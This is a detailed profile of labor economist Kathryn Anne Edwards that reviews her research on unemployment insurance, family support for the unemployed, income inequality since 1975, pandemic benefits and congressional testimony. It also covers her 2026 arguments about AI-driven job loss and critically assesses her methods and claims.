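# Kathryn Anne Edwards, labor economist and columnist: her work on unemployment, the safety net and AI

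## Training and first research: who supports people who lose their jobs

Kathryn Anne Edwards is an American labor economist. She is an independent policy consultant, writes a weekly column on the economy for Bloomberg and has testified before Congress three times, according to the Roosevelt Institute's author page, *Kathryn Anne Edwards*. Her 2026 writing on AI and job loss draws on more than a decade of research into what happens to people after they lose a job and who pays to support them.

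Edwards graduated from the University of Texas at Austin in 2007 and taught English in Prague for a year. She then worked for three years at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning think tank in Washington, before starting a PhD in economics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to UC Davis's profile, *Kathryn Anne Edwards*. She was at EPI from 2008 to 2011, during the worst of the Great Recession, and several of her reports there were about people trying to start work in it. EPI's page, *Kathryn Anne Edwards*, lists *The Kids Aren't Alright*, *The Class of 2010* and *The class of 2011*, the last with the subtitle "Young workers face a dire labor market without a safety net". The phrase "without a safety net" is literally true of unemployment benefits, because the US program pays only people with a record of earnings, and a person who leaves school and finds no job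 doesn't have one.

At Wisconsin she looked for ideas outside the economics department. In the *Alumni Profile* of the university's Center for Demography and Ecology, she credits seminars at the center, and the university's poverty seminar, with the ideas for her job market paper (the paper a new PhD shows to employers), her first three publications and her first grant from the National Institutes of Health. Their influence shows in her dissertation. Labor economists who study job loss tend to focus on the public benefit, while demographers study families. She combined the two by studying how public and private support interact when someone loses a job.

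### How unemployment insurance works

Unemployment insurance (UI) pays weekly benefits, for a limited time, to eligible workers who lose a job. *Unemployment Insurance*, a chapter in an online book on work law and COVID-19, counts 53 different sets of rules for who can claim, because the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands each run their own program. The rules are broadly similar because the federal government taxes employers' payrolls, then credits most of that tax back to employers where the state's program meets federal conditions.

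Separate state payroll taxes fund regular benefits, and in nearly every state only employers pay them. Under a rule called experience rating, an employer's tax rate rises when more of its former workers draw benefits. Firms that lay off a lot of people therefore pay more of the cost, but employers also have a reason to contest former workers' claims.

To qualify for unemployment insurance, a worker must have earned a minimum amount or worked a minimum time during a "base period" of about a year before the claim. The state calculates the weekly benefit from those past wages, within a set minimum and maximum. Economists measure how generous benefits are by the replacement rate, which is the weekly benefit as a share of the old weekly wage. Someone who earned $800 a week and now gets $400 has a replacement rate of 50 percent. Benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states. When a state's unemployment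 rate is high and rising, a permanent federal–state program adds 13 or 20 weeks. Congress has often voted for additional support in recessions, and it did so on a far larger scale in the pandemic.

Most people who quit their jobs don't qualify for unemployment benefits. States generally require that workers lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and they accept only a narrow set of reasons for quitting. The regular system also excludes independent contractors and the self-employed, because no employer pays unemployment tax on their earnings.

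Brown, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *Who supports young workers through job loss*, cite an estimate that 29 percent of displaced workers with enough past earnings receive unemployment insurance. Excluding those who quickly find another job only raises the figure to 45 percent. The main reason is that eligible people do not apply. Where a worker lives also matters. Edwards wrote in *The Racial Disparity in Unemployment Benefits* (2020) that Southern states have both the lowest benefits and the lowest rates of receipt among Black workers.

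### Whether families step in

A large share of unemployed people get little or nothing from unemployment insurance. It is hard to study whether their relatives make up the difference, because nobody files paperwork for money from family or friends, which economists call private transfers.

Edwards went to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968 and keeps following the children once they set up their own households. It interviewed people yearly through 1996 and every second year from 1997. For an early version of the research, Edwards (2014), in *Measuring the Response of the Private Safety Net to Job Separation*, took 17,268 heads of household aged 25 to 54 and estimated this equation:

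Tᵢₜ = βXᵢₜ + γUᵢₜ + θᵢ + μₜ + εᵢₜ

T is 1 if person i received money from a relative outside the household in year t, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the person has just gone from a job to unemployment. X covers other things that change over time, such as age and marital status, μ captures effects common to everyone in a given year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The most important term, θ, gives each person their own baseline, so γ compares someone's chance of getting family money in the year of a job loss with the same person's chance in other years. Parents who send a check every year, whether or not their child has a job, therefore don't raise the estimate.

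The estimate of γ was 0.025, meaning that becoming unemployed raised the chance of getting money from family by 2.5 percentage points, or about 35 percent of the 7.1 percent average. The same people were less likely than usual to get money in the survey before the job loss, and the effect had nearly vanished by the survey after it. People who were still unemployed from one survey to the next got no extra help. This evidence suggests that families respond to the loss of a paycheck but do not keep replacing it, which is a problem for anyone whose unemployment outlasts 26 weeks of UI.

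Edwards then tested whether relatives give less when the state gives more. She used the benefit each worker could have claimed under the law of their state and year, rather than whether they drew UI, because someone with generous parents may not bother to claim. A higher replacement rate went with slightly less family help. But a worker's benefit also depends on the worker's own wages, so she reran the test using the average benefit her whole sample would have received under each state's rules, which varies only with the law. The link shrank to almost zero (a coefficient of −0.001). A separate analysis of 2,086 unemployment spells, with controls for the parents' age, income and work, also showed no clear link. Edwards concluded that families who send money will send it whatever the size of the UI check.

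Only 351 of those 2,086 spells, about one in six, came with any family money, a figure that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Most unemployed people never receive this help, so the 35 percent increase does not make it a safety net for them.

In 2015 Edwards narrowed the sample to young workers and got much more striking results. *Who Helps the Unemployed?*, a conference paper from that year, reported that unemployment "nearly doubles" the probability of receiving money from family, and that eligibility for UI cuts that probability by nearly half. Edwards's 2015 working paper of the same title reported smaller effects, with unemployment raising the probability by 50 percent and UI eligibility halving that increase. Suppose 10 in 100 young workers get money from family in an ordinary year. On the conference paper's figures, unemployment raises that to nearly 20, and UI eligibility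 brings it most of the way back to 10. On the working paper's figures, unemployment raises it to 15, and UI eligibility brings it down to 12 or 13. Estimates that change this much between two drafts in one year are probably sensitive to the choice of sample or model, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size.

Both drafts concluded that when states tighten UI eligibility, families absorb part of the loss. In the journal article, *Who helps the unemployed?*, Edwards (2020) widened the sample from young workers to workers in general. She again found that unemployment leads families to give money, this time across every demographic group, and that this help has grown over the years. But the help was only "weakly related to UI availability", so the article does not extend the drafts' conclusion to the workforce as a whole.

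The versions conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 2014 paper tested how generous benefits were, and the 2015 drafts tested whether a worker could get any. A father may not care whether his daughter's weekly benefit is $300 or $350 but still give her money when she gets nothing. Young workers are also the most likely to fail the earnings test and, quite possibly, to have parents who still feel responsible for them. An effect that is strong among them could easily fade in a sample with many older workers. This explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one.

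The 2020 result is mostly evidence against the idea that families fill the gaps the state leaves. If family help barely depends on UI, a worker who is shut out of UI cannot count on relatives to send more. The finding also supports the case for expanding UI, since a more generous benefit would not just replace money that parents were going to send anyway.

Other researchers partly disagree. Coombs (2022) used monthly bank records, which can show responses that the PSID's yearly data blur. After job losses in 2019 and 2020, payments from other people through apps rose by up to $25 a month on average, then fell once UI benefits began. This suggests that UI displaced some private support, which is evidence against a weak link between the two, but a worker would hardly notice losing $25 a month. Dalton (2017), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics working with the PSID, found a different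 limit on family support. People receive more from family when they are unemployed, but less when a sibling is unemployed. This limit matters in a recession, when parents may have to support two unemployed children from one budget.

### What the help costs the parents

By late 2016 Edwards had joined the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and had shifted her focus from people who lose their jobs to the people who send them money. Edwards, Wething and Wenger (2016) presented a first version of this research, *An Examination of Parents with an Unemployed Adult Child*, at a conference. Edwards and Wenger (2017) followed with the full working paper, *Parents with an Unemployed Adult Child*.

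They used PSID data from 1985 to 2013 to link mothers to adult children living in homes of their own. The published article uses 4,500 mother–child pairs, according to IZA's *How parents pay for their unemployed adult children* (2019). They chose mothers because the survey often loses track of fathers after a divorce, though most of the outcomes cover the mother's whole household. They counted a child as unemployed in any calendar year with at least one week of unemployment, if the child had worked at least 26 weeks the year before. Half of these episodes came before the child turned 30. The mothers' ages at the time clustered around 57, when most people are trying to save for retirement.

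Like the earlier research, the paper compares a mother in the year her child is unemployed with the same mother in other years.

| Outcome | Mothers | Change in the year of the child's unemployment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending a child money | All | +1.8 percentage points | 7.2% |
| Amount sent | All | +$76 | $336 |
| Household spending on food | All | −$256 | $6,904 |
| Weeks worked | Under 62 | +0.6 | 35.3 |
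| Weeks worked by the couple | Under 62, with a partner | +1.0 | 73.9 |
| Share of income saved in a pension | Under 62 | −0.14 percentage points | 0.66% |

Food spending fell by about 4 percent and stayed lower for two years after the child's unemployment ended. The extra work came from mothers who already worked full-time or close to it, and Edwards and Wenger put it at three days a year in a research brief. Pension saving fell by about a fifth from a very small base, and that estimate draws on fewer years of data because the survey has regularly included pension questions only since 1999. Among mothers over 70, who have little room to work more, the value of vehicles fell by $911, and some may have given the child their car.

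Mothers sent $76 more but cut $256 from food alone, a mismatch that Edwards and Wenger acknowledge. The survey may miss some help, such as groceries, rent or a shared credit card. A child's job loss may also frighten parents into saving cash in case of another. Edwards and Wenger advise readers to trust the direction of the estimates more than their size, which seems right.

The pattern may also have a less favorable explanation. Comparing a mother with herself removes everything about her that stays fixed, but not other things that change when her child loses a job. If a big local employer closes, a daughter may lose her job while her mother, who lives nearby, loses overtime and cuts back on food. Edwards and Wenger control for unemployment in the mother's own home and for the state's unemployment rate, which helps, but a statewide rate can miss a local closure. Cause can also run the other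 way, since a son who knows his parents will cover the rent may be quicker to leave a bad job or slower to take the next one. The PSID often has no record of why a spell of unemployment began, so the data cannot settle this. Neither line of research reveals much about what may be the largest form of help, letting an adult child move back home. A child who does so stops being a head of household, and the survey no longer collects the details of that child's working life.

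In the journal version, *Parents with an Unemployed Adult Child* (2019), Edwards and Wenger kept the main findings but cautioned that they vary a good deal from mother to mother. Edwards told IZA that for individuals "most of the changes were small", but she was concerned about the total. When parents insure their children against unemployment, they put their own retirement at risk, and the children's coverage depends on "how willing and wealthy their parents are". Unemployment is also more common in some families than in others, and Edwards and Wenger warn that the risk may be concentrated in the families with the least money to cover it.

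## From RAND to public writing, 2016 to 2025

Edwards moved from Wisconsin to RAND between November 2015 and November 2016, though her published biographies don't give the dates she joined or left. She told CDE, Wisconsin's demography center, that she had her choice of offers and picked RAND because it would expose her to the questions and methods of other disciplines. She was also a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Besides the research on parents, her many projects at RAND covered women with science PhDs, older women who divorce or whose husbands become disabled, the recovery in Puerto Rico and the National Guard's Youth ChalleNGe program.

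### What if pay had kept up with the economy?

Edwards's work on income at RAND brought her into national politics. She wrote *Trends in Income From 1975 to 2018* (Price and Edwards, 2020) with Carter Price, a mathematician at RAND, and the Fair Work Center, a workers' rights group, funded it. *Trends in Income* compared the growth of Americans' incomes with the growth of the economy. It found that for two decades after the Second World War, the incomes of poor and rich families grew at roughly the same pace as the economy. After 1975, most incomes grew more slowly than the economy, while those at the top grew faster.

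Price and Edwards relied mainly on the Current Population Survey, in which the government asks people each year about their income in the previous year. They counted taxable income, meaning pay, business and farm income, interest, rent and dividends. The survey measures the highest incomes poorly, because the public data replace very high incomes with a maximum value to protect privacy, and because rich people more often refuse to answer. They corrected for this with the World Inequality Database, which draws on tax records. For each slice of the top tenth, such as the 95th to the 99th percentile, they fitted a curve whose average matched the tax data, then used the curve to adjust the incomes in the survey.

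They summed up each group's growth in one number, omega:

ω = 100% × (actual income − starting income) ÷ (counterfactual income − starting income)

The counterfactual is what the group would have earned if its income had grown as fast as GDP per person. An ω of 100 percent means income kept pace with GDP per person, and zero means it only kept pace with prices.

A full-time worker at the 25th percentile of income made $28,000 in 1975, measured in 2018 dollars. GDP per person grew by 118 percent from then to 2018. If income at that percentile had grown as fast, it would have reached about $61,000, but it reached $33,000. It rose by $5,000 instead of $33,000, so ω is 15 percent. The table gives the results for people aged 25 to 54 who worked full-time for at least 40 weeks of the year.

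| Position among full-time workers | 1975 | 2018 | 2018 if income had grown with the economy | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $28,000 | $33,000 | $61,000 | 15% |
| Median | $42,000 | $50,000 | $92,000 | 16% |
| 75th percentile | $58,000 | $81,000 | $126,000 | 34% |
| 90th percentile | $77,000 | $133,000 | $168,000 | 62% |
| 95th percentile | $91,000 | $191,000 | $198,000 | 94% |
| 99th percentile | $257,000 | $761,000 | $560,000 | 166% |
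| Average of the top 1% | $289,000 | $1,384,000 | $630,000 | 321% |

ω is easy to mistake for a growth rate. Price and Edwards (2021) reported in *A New Approach to Measuring Income Inequality Over Recent Decades* that the 25th-percentile worker's income grew by 18 percent. But in *A $2.5 Trillion Question* (2020), a RAND essay for general readers, they had given an earlier estimate of ω as the growth rate, writing that income at the bottom "only rose 13.5 percent". Senator Bernie Sanders's office later made the same mistake in a press release, *Nearly $80 Trillion Redistributed from the Bottom 90% to the Top 1%*, which put the income growth of the top 1 percent at 321.6 percent. The figures in the table imply about 379 percent, so the error weakened the senator's case.

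Women did better than men by this measure. At the median, Price and Edwards found that white women who worked full-time got 57 percent of the growth they would have had at the economy's pace and Black women 41 percent, compared with 16 percent for Black men and 12 percent for white men. But ω compares each group with its own starting point, so the pay gap of 1975 would have remained even if every group had scored 100 percent. At the economy's pace, white women's median income would have been $61,000 and white men's $109,000.

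Among all adults with any income, including part-time workers, ω at the 25th percentile was 55 percent instead of 15. Price and Edwards attribute much of that difference to people working more hours, especially women, rather than to higher hourly pay.

### The $47 trillion

Price and Edwards calculated their headline totals from shares of income. People below the 90th percentile received 67 percent of taxable income in 1975 and 50 percent in 2018. If their share had not fallen, they would have received $2.5 trillion more in 2018 and $47 trillion more from 1975 to 2018.

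The paper's abstract also gives the $2.5 trillion as 67 percent of what the group actually received. This is hard to reconcile with those shares, because going from 50 to 67 percent of the same total is an increase of about a third. The difference may arise because the paper describes the fixed share as a share of GDP, not of taxable income, but it is safer not to rely on the 67 percent figure.

The choice of measures raises bigger problems. GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines and buildings, which is not income to anyone. Taxable income leaves out employers' spending on health insurance, a non-cash benefit to workers that has grown a lot. Both choices widen the gap. In their essay for general readers, Price and Edwards called these "fair objections" but replied that GDP per person is still a meaningful benchmark because the bottom 90 percent roughly matched it for three decades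 after the war.

That reply is reasonable but incomplete. GDP per person also rises when more of the population works, as happened when women entered the workforce in large numbers, and there is no reason that should raise the pay of people already working full-time. The starting year also matters. Price and Edwards note that weak growth from 1969 to 1974 had reduced inequality, so 1975 was an unusually equal year to measure from.

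The paper's totals also leave out taxes and government transfers, such as food stamps and unemployment benefits. This is sensible for studying market income but not for studying how well people live, and it is a slightly odd omission for an economist who specializes in the safety net.

Price and Edwards also did not try to explain why the gap opened. They mention technology, weaker unions and globalization only as causes that others have proposed. Their counterfactual holds the size of the economy fixed and divides it differently, so it cannot show that any policy would have delivered the $47 trillion. Political users of the figure have been less careful. Pitchfork Economics, a podcast hosted by the investor Nick Hanauer, said in 2020 that $50 trillion had been "diverted" from workers to the richest 1 percent, and Sanders's office wrote of wealth "redistributed" to the same group. These descriptions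 are slightly off even as accounting, because the top 1 percent gained only part of the share that the bottom 90 percent lost. The share of the top 1 percent rose by 13 percentage points, from 9 to 22, and the rest went to people between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

Researchers mainly dispute how much inequality has risen. Winship, a policy researcher who testified to the Senate Budget Committee, relied on estimates by the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter that the top 1 percent's share of national income before tax rose only from 9 percent in 1979 to 13 percent in 2015. Winship added that even these figures leave out most of what federal policy does to reduce inequality. In reply to Auten and Splinter, Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* cited other evidence, including a 7.5-point rise in the top 1 percent's share of wealth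 between 1989 and 2019, which would be strange if top incomes had barely moved. Neither side was writing about Price and Edwards, but if Auten and Splinter are right, the $47 trillion estimate is much too high.

Price updated the work alone in February 2025. The gap for the bottom 90 percent was $3.9 trillion in 2023 and $79 trillion since 1975, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*. Only part of the increase from $47 trillion reflects rising inequality, because the new total also covers five more years and is in 2023 dollars.

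The table of full-time workers is the most useful part of the original paper. It shows that income at the 25th percentile was $28,000 in 1975, 1979 and 1989. Different choices about health insurance or GDP would shrink the gap between that worker's income growth and economic growth, but only very large adjustments would close it.

### Unemployment insurance in the pandemic

Low pay also means low unemployment benefits, because states base benefits on pay. A worker earning $33,000 a year makes about $635 a week. Replacing half of that, which Edwards describes as the federal government's intention, would take about $317 a week, but Mississippi's maximum in 2020 was $235.

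When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, Congress expanded unemployment benefits without waiting for states like Mississippi to change their rules. The CARES Act, its main relief law that spring, added $600 a week in federal money to every state benefit. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people the regular system excludes, such as the self-employed, gig workers and people with short work histories. Another program paid extra weeks of benefits to people who had used up their state benefits. The $600 supplement ended in July 2020, and a law passed that December restored it at $300 a week. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, puts the federal cost at more than $650 billion by September 2021.

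In July 2020, just before the $600 ran out, Edwards argued that it was hiding a racial gap in the state programs. At 50 percent replacement, someone earning $50,000 a year should get $481 a week. Massachusetts, with a cap of $823, would pay that in full. Mississippi would pay a worker with the same record $235, or 24 percent of the old wage.

Black workers are more likely to live in states with low caps on benefits, though no state pays them less by law. One in four lives in Texas, Florida or Georgia, while Vermont, Maine and Montana have almost no Black workers. Edwards found that the states' maximum weekly benefits averaged $463 when she weighted each state by its number of white workers and $423 when she weighted by Black workers. The $40 difference adds up to $1,040 over 26 weeks.

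She traced state control of the programs to the 1930s, when it satisfied both Northern Democrats, who wanted federal support for workers, and Southern Democrats, who wanted to keep that support from Black workers.

Her arithmetic also shows that the flat $600 supplement helped by raising the two averages to $1,063 and $1,023, which cuts the gap from almost 9 percent to less than 4. But these are averages of maximum benefits, and Edwards acknowledged that she had not measured what people actually received. A cap doesn't affect a worker whose benefit would fall below it anyway, and a state with a low cap could in principle be lenient in other ways.

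Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff (2022), in *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System*, came much closer to doing so. The Department of Labor requires states to audit a random sample of claims, both paid and denied. The auditors check each worker's earnings and reason for leaving the job, and claimants report their race. Skandalis and colleagues used these audits to build a national sample of claimants from 2002 to 2017. States found 76 percent of white claimants and 61 percent of Black claimants eligible. Including those who got nothing, white claimants received benefits equal to 36 percent of their earlier wages and Black claimants 29 percent, which is 18.3 percent lower.

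To separate the causes, they used white claimants only to work out how each state turns a work history into a benefit, then applied those rules to everyone. Differences in state rules accounted for a gap of 8.4 percent, and differences in work history, such as lower earnings before the job loss, accounted for 10.2 percent. They found no remaining gap that would suggest officials treat Black and white claimants with the same record in the same state differently.

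Edwards was right that state rules alone create a racial gap. Her rough method even produced a similar number, though partly by luck, because she looked only at caps. But the rules explain a bit less than half of the difference. A single national benefit formula would leave the rest in place, since it would still pay less to people with lower past earnings. Skandalis and colleagues point out that those earnings may themselves reflect discrimination.

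They also tested the best argument for letting states differ, that each can fit its program to local conditions. If that were happening, extra benefits would be worth about the same everywhere, but they found that raising benefits would do more good, at a lower cost, in the states with the most Black claimants.

By early 2021 Edwards had moved from describing the problem to proposing that the federal government take over unemployment insurance. In *Pandemic 'Completely Changing The Way We Treat Unemployment'*, Edwards (2021) called federal intervention the "true policy innovation" of the recession and noted that 19 states' benefit funds were in the red. Her best argument is that states have even less reason to keep their own programs generous or solvent if they expect Congress to step in during every recession. Congress will end up paying either way, so it might as well pay through one system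 that works.

She also wanted "automatic triggers" that would raise and extend benefits when unemployment climbs and reduce them as it falls, without a new vote each time. She argued that unemployed people make a weak lobby because most of them are not unemployed for long. She read early research as showing few drawbacks to generous benefits in a recession.

### Advice and testimony

Edwards's interest in gaps in the safety net had already led her to the National Academy of Social Insurance, an organization of experts on programs such as Social Security. She was on the planning committee for its 2019 conference, which covered new risks facing younger generations, including automation. She organized the session on housing costs, student debt, unemployment, and caring for children and aging parents at the same time, while someone else covered automation. She later became a visiting fellow at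 Capita, a think tank concerned with children and families.

Her three appearances before Congress came within seven months. On September 20, 2023, she spoke to the Senate Subcommittee on Economic Policy about child care. Edwards (2023), in *Child Care Since the Pandemic*, called it a market failure and gave four reasons:

- It is expensive and getting more so. The price of day care and preschool had risen 248 percent since 1991, against 126 percent for prices overall.
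- There is too little of it. Before the pandemic, by one estimate, half the country lived in areas with more than three children for every licensed place.
- It cannot become much more efficient. Small children need an adult's attention, for which there is "no technological substitute".
- Its price does not reflect its value in letting parents work and in helping children later in life.

An economist who favors free markets could accept the first three points and still reject the label. Haircuts and string quartets also get more expensive because nobody can speed them up much, which is not usually a reason to subsidize them. The argument depends on the fourth point. If good care makes children more productive adults, other people gain from it too, and parents who pay only for their own benefit will buy too little of it. Edwards also argues that parents who lose child care, typically mothers,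 work less. She warned that letting federal pandemic support for the industry end would shrink the workforce while the country was still fighting inflation.

On November 15 she made the same argument to the Joint Economic Committee at a hearing on aging and the federal deficit. In *Aging Americans and a Waning Workforce*, Edwards (2023) noted that people on average pay more to the government than they receive while they work, and receive more than they pay when they don't. A small generation that follows a large one therefore has to work more to bring in the same taxes. The share of adults in the labor force had fallen from 67.3 percent in 2000 to 62.8 percent because, as the baby boomers aged, people aged 25 to 54 made up a smaller share of adults. People in that age group were still working or looking for work at close to record rates.

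She proposed bringing more people into work and making it easier to have children. She argued for child care, paid leave, paid sick days, a right to part-time and flexible work, and full coverage of fertility treatment. Drawing on the study of recessions she had begun at EPI, she calculated that the country had fewer jobs than before the latest recession began in 57 percent of the months since January 2000. People born in 1983 spent most of their twenties in such a labor market, and she suggested that this kind of insecurity was one reason people were having fewer children. This link is plausible but hard to prove, and she said that no single factor explains the decline.

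On April 11, 2024, the House Ways and Means Committee held the third hearing, whose title referred to "expanding the success" of the 2017 tax cuts. In *Expanding the Success of the 2017 Tax Relief to Help Hardworking Americans*, Edwards (2024) told the committee that the law "was a failure". In her view, its clearest results were higher incomes for the richest Americans and a record year for corporate share buybacks, with no significant wage gains for the bottom 90 percent.

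### Leaving research for a wider audience

Edwards was still at RAND in 2021, and by the November 2023 hearing the Joint Economic Committee listed her as an independent economic policy consultant. While at RAND, she had already briefed journalists on the "chaos" in state unemployment systems, according to the National Press Foundation, and discussed women leaving work in the pandemic on the podcast of Wisconsin's Institute for Research on Poverty.

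Her biographies don't give a start date for her Bloomberg column. She also co-hosts a podcast, *Optimist Economy*. On her author page at the advocacy group MomsRising, where she published a post in September 2025, she wrote that the podcast had recently started and that its purpose was to explain why Americans should feel hopeful about the economy.

Her social media posts often turn an official table into a comparison that anyone can follow. In June 2025, for example, Edwards (2025) compared the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of what that year's tax and spending bill would give the richest tenth of households with the average food stamp benefit for households of different sizes and with Medicaid's yearly spending per person. The method suits a short post, but it also makes it easy to choose the most unflattering comparison, and no reviewer checks that choice.

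In her fullest public explanation for the change, a 2026 interview with Pitchfork Economics, Edwards talked about how to reach people rather than about RAND. She argued that experts use their expertise as an excuse not to communicate in the way other people prefer. She had learned that "you have to meet people where they are", which for her meant TikTok. It was awkward at first. At professional conferences, other economists would mention the journals that had accepted their papers, and she would say she was on TikTok. Many have since told her they would hate to do it themselves but are glad she does.

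On October 21, 2025, she announced in a post that she had a contract with the publisher Norton for her first book. She said her aim as a writer is to persuade readers that the country's best economic years are still to come and that they can bring those years about.

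## How AI entered her writing: job loss as a familiar problem

AI appeared late in Edwards's public work. In the autumn of 2025 she was posting about the government shutdown, the gender pay gap, spending on immigration enforcement and jobs with unpredictable schedules. In a post early in 2026, she set aside the AI bubble as "well trod territory" and introduced a Bloomberg column about the economy's dependence on a different industry, health care.

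She took up AI and jobs that spring. *If AI Gets Hired, America Can Handle It*, a March 24 episode of her podcast Optimist Economy, placed AI in a line of technologies that had slowly ended the work of switchboard operators, typists and secretaries. Three Bloomberg columns followed: *AI Can Lead to a Fix of This Broken Government Program*, *Is AI Coming for Your Job? A Bigger Government Can Help* and *AI Anxiety Won't Be Eased by Universal Basic Income*. She told Pitchfork Economics that in all three she assumed AI would cause job losses, whether subtle or catastrophic, and asked what the government should do about them.

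She explained her reasoning at length in that interview and in another, around June 2026, with Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. The Platformer piece, *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, is fuller. *Optimist Economy Co-Host Kathryn Anne Edwards* (Burke, 2026), a podcast dated June 3, covers the subject in about six of its 47 minutes.

### Why she does not want a number

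Edwards told Platformer that she believes AI is already causing both job loss and job growth. She doubts that anyone will ever know which is larger.

Layoffs rarely have a single cause. Newton asked about Amazon and Salesforce, which had cited AI when they cut staff. Edwards replied that a company may simultaneously expect AI to let it run with fewer people, have hired too many during the pandemic, and want to carry less risk in an uncertain economy. She said it then cites AI in the press release because shareholders reward that explanation most. She thinks the company might not know which reason mattered.

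Official statistics don't settle the question either. The Argument points out that monthly jobs data record what happened but not why, so news that the tech sector lost 57,000 jobs in a year doesn't mean that AI coding agents replaced 57,000 developers. Economists can look for occupations that depart from their past trends, but Edwards says that, decades later, they still have no reliable total for the jobs that computers created and destroyed. Almost a century of US productivity figures also shows no jump for computers, the internet or Microsoft Office. Her explanation is that engineers can develop a technology quickly, but workplaces take a long time to adopt it and even longer to change whom they hire.

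She then asks why anyone needs the number, and whether the government would act differently if 7 million people lost their jobs instead of 7.5 million. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which the think tank Equitable Growth published in late 2026, also argues that uncertainty about the size and speed of AI job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

This argument is convincing for unemployment benefits, which pay people who lose a job whatever the cause and cost more or less as the number of claims changes. It is less convincing for everything else. Her two numbers are close together, which helps her argument, but a program to help 15 million people change careers would look very different from one for 5 million. The cause also matters, because someone whose old job will come back needs money for a few months, while someone whose occupation is disappearing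 needs a new occupation. Edwards's partial answer is to sort people by how long they have been out of work instead of by why they lost the job.

### The "idle class"

Some people in the AI industry expect the job losses to be permanent. Newton and Edwards both attribute to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the idea of an "idle class" of people who will never work again. Edwards agrees that a firm that needed 200 people may get by with 20 who use AI, and says this will "absolutely" happen. But she rejects the idea that the other 180 are then out of work for good.

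Edwards calls the idea that AI will create a permanent class of unemployed workers "borderline absurd", though she can imagine it happening if a lot went wrong. Factories employed many shoemakers in 1905 and will employ very few in 2105, she says, and nobody expects this to leave the country with a permanent class of idle shoemakers. Most people who lose a job look for another and find one, and she puts the average unemployment spell at under three months. A small share cannot find work with the resume they have, and she grants that this share could grow. But the US has about 170 million workers, and she argues that too few of them hold jobs exposed to AI for tens of millions to end up permanently unemployed. Even a severe tech recession would be limited to one industry, and the economy has recovered from many such recessions.

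The weak point in this argument is the assumption that AI will stay within the occupations now exposed to it. Shoemakers could move to other work because a shoe machine only makes shoes. People who fear an idle class think AI will be able to do the next job as well. Someone who works in AI made a similar argument to Edwards, saying that AI differs from earlier technologies because it will replace human intelligence. She took this as an insult to factory workers because it implied that their work required no intelligence. She was right about the insult, but that doesn't refute the economic claim. If software can learn a new occupation faster than a laid-off person can, the history of shoemaking is a poor guide. No employment data so far show this happening, and Edwards notes that the loudest predictions come from the founders of AI companies, who gain by making their product sound unprecedented.

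That exchange is also part of why she calls the alarm over AI "classist". She told Pitchfork Economics that the country already has about 7.5 million unemployed people, more than the lowest estimates of AI job loss, and that the people worried about office jobs show little interest in them. "Where is their crisis?" she asked. Her charge is about whose unemployment counts as an emergency, not whether the forecasts are right. She has a good case, since most people who lose jobs today get no unemployment insurance and few people in the AI debate seem to have noticed.

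Her comparison mixes the number of people unemployed at one moment, 7.5 million, with estimates of the jobs AI will eliminate over some longer period. Comparing both over a year would strengthen her argument. If the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months, a pool of 7.5 million people turns over more than four times a year, which makes over 30 million spells. If AI eliminated 15 million jobs over five years, it would add 3 million job losses a year, about a tenth of what the labor market already handles. However, people whose work AI has taken over may not be able to look for the same kind of job they had before, as many of today's unemployed can.

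### The pandemic comparison

Edwards's favorite evidence that the country can survive mass job loss is the spring of 2020. The US economy lost 22.5 million jobs in about five weeks, and half of the workers in leisure and hospitality lost theirs within three. The estimates of AI job loss she has seen range from 5 to 15 million. As a share of today's workforce of 170 million, the pandemic loss would be 13 percent and the AI losses between 3 and 9 percent. During the pandemic, Congress patched the unemployment system, sent people checks, let them postpone loan payments and protected them from eviction. The economy returned to its previous size fairly quickly, and the labor market recovered within three years. "So the job loss isn't scary," she told Pitchfork Economics, arguing that everything depends on how well the government responds.

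The obvious objection is that many pandemic layoffs were temporary. When restaurants reopened, they needed cooks and waiters again, and some rehired the same people. An insurer that has switched to software for claims processing won't need its old claims department back when business picks up. Newton came close to raising this objection when asking what had let the economy reabsorb people whose jobs disappeared overnight. Edwards answered that demand came back, and that the recovery "wasn't about the type of job that was lost". In her view, the problem was that people had no income, and the government should respond to the person rather than the former employer.

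That answers about half of the objection. Replacing people's income keeps them housed and spending, and their spending protects other people's jobs. This works whether a pandemic or AI caused the layoff, but it does not find a claims processor a new occupation. For that part of the argument, Edwards has to rely on the longer history of workers who changed trades, and Optimist Economy itself describes the American record of helping those workers as poor.

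The comparison also has a political problem that follows from her own argument. Congress moved fast in 2020 because the crisis and its cause were obvious. If AI job loss is gradual, mixed with other causes and impossible to count, as Edwards expects, Congress could easily go ten years without acting. She told Newton that rising unemployment helps the case for reform because voters see "good" people out of work, not just "lazy" ones. A slow loss spread across many occupations might never have that effect. The pandemic is therefore a better argument for fixing the system in advance, as she has wanted since 2021, than for trusting Congress to improvise as well a second time.

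### What is happening to young workers

Newton also asked her about two sets of figures. In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employment in 18 occupations with high exposure to AI had fallen by 0.2 percent, while employment in all other occupations had risen by 0.8 percent. Edwards called this "illustrative, but not definitive". She said many companies that hire for the exposed occupations depend on investors' money and may be holding back because interest rates could rise again. That explanation is plausible for startups but less so for the many banks, insurers and government offices that employ people in those occupations.

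The second set came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had fallen by about 1 percent since late 2022. Workers under 25 had lost the most, mainly because firms were not creating entry-level jobs. Edwards said this made "a lot more intuitive sense" than mass layoffs, since a firm whose workers get more done with a chatbot can expand without hiring anyone. But she thinks other forces matter much more.

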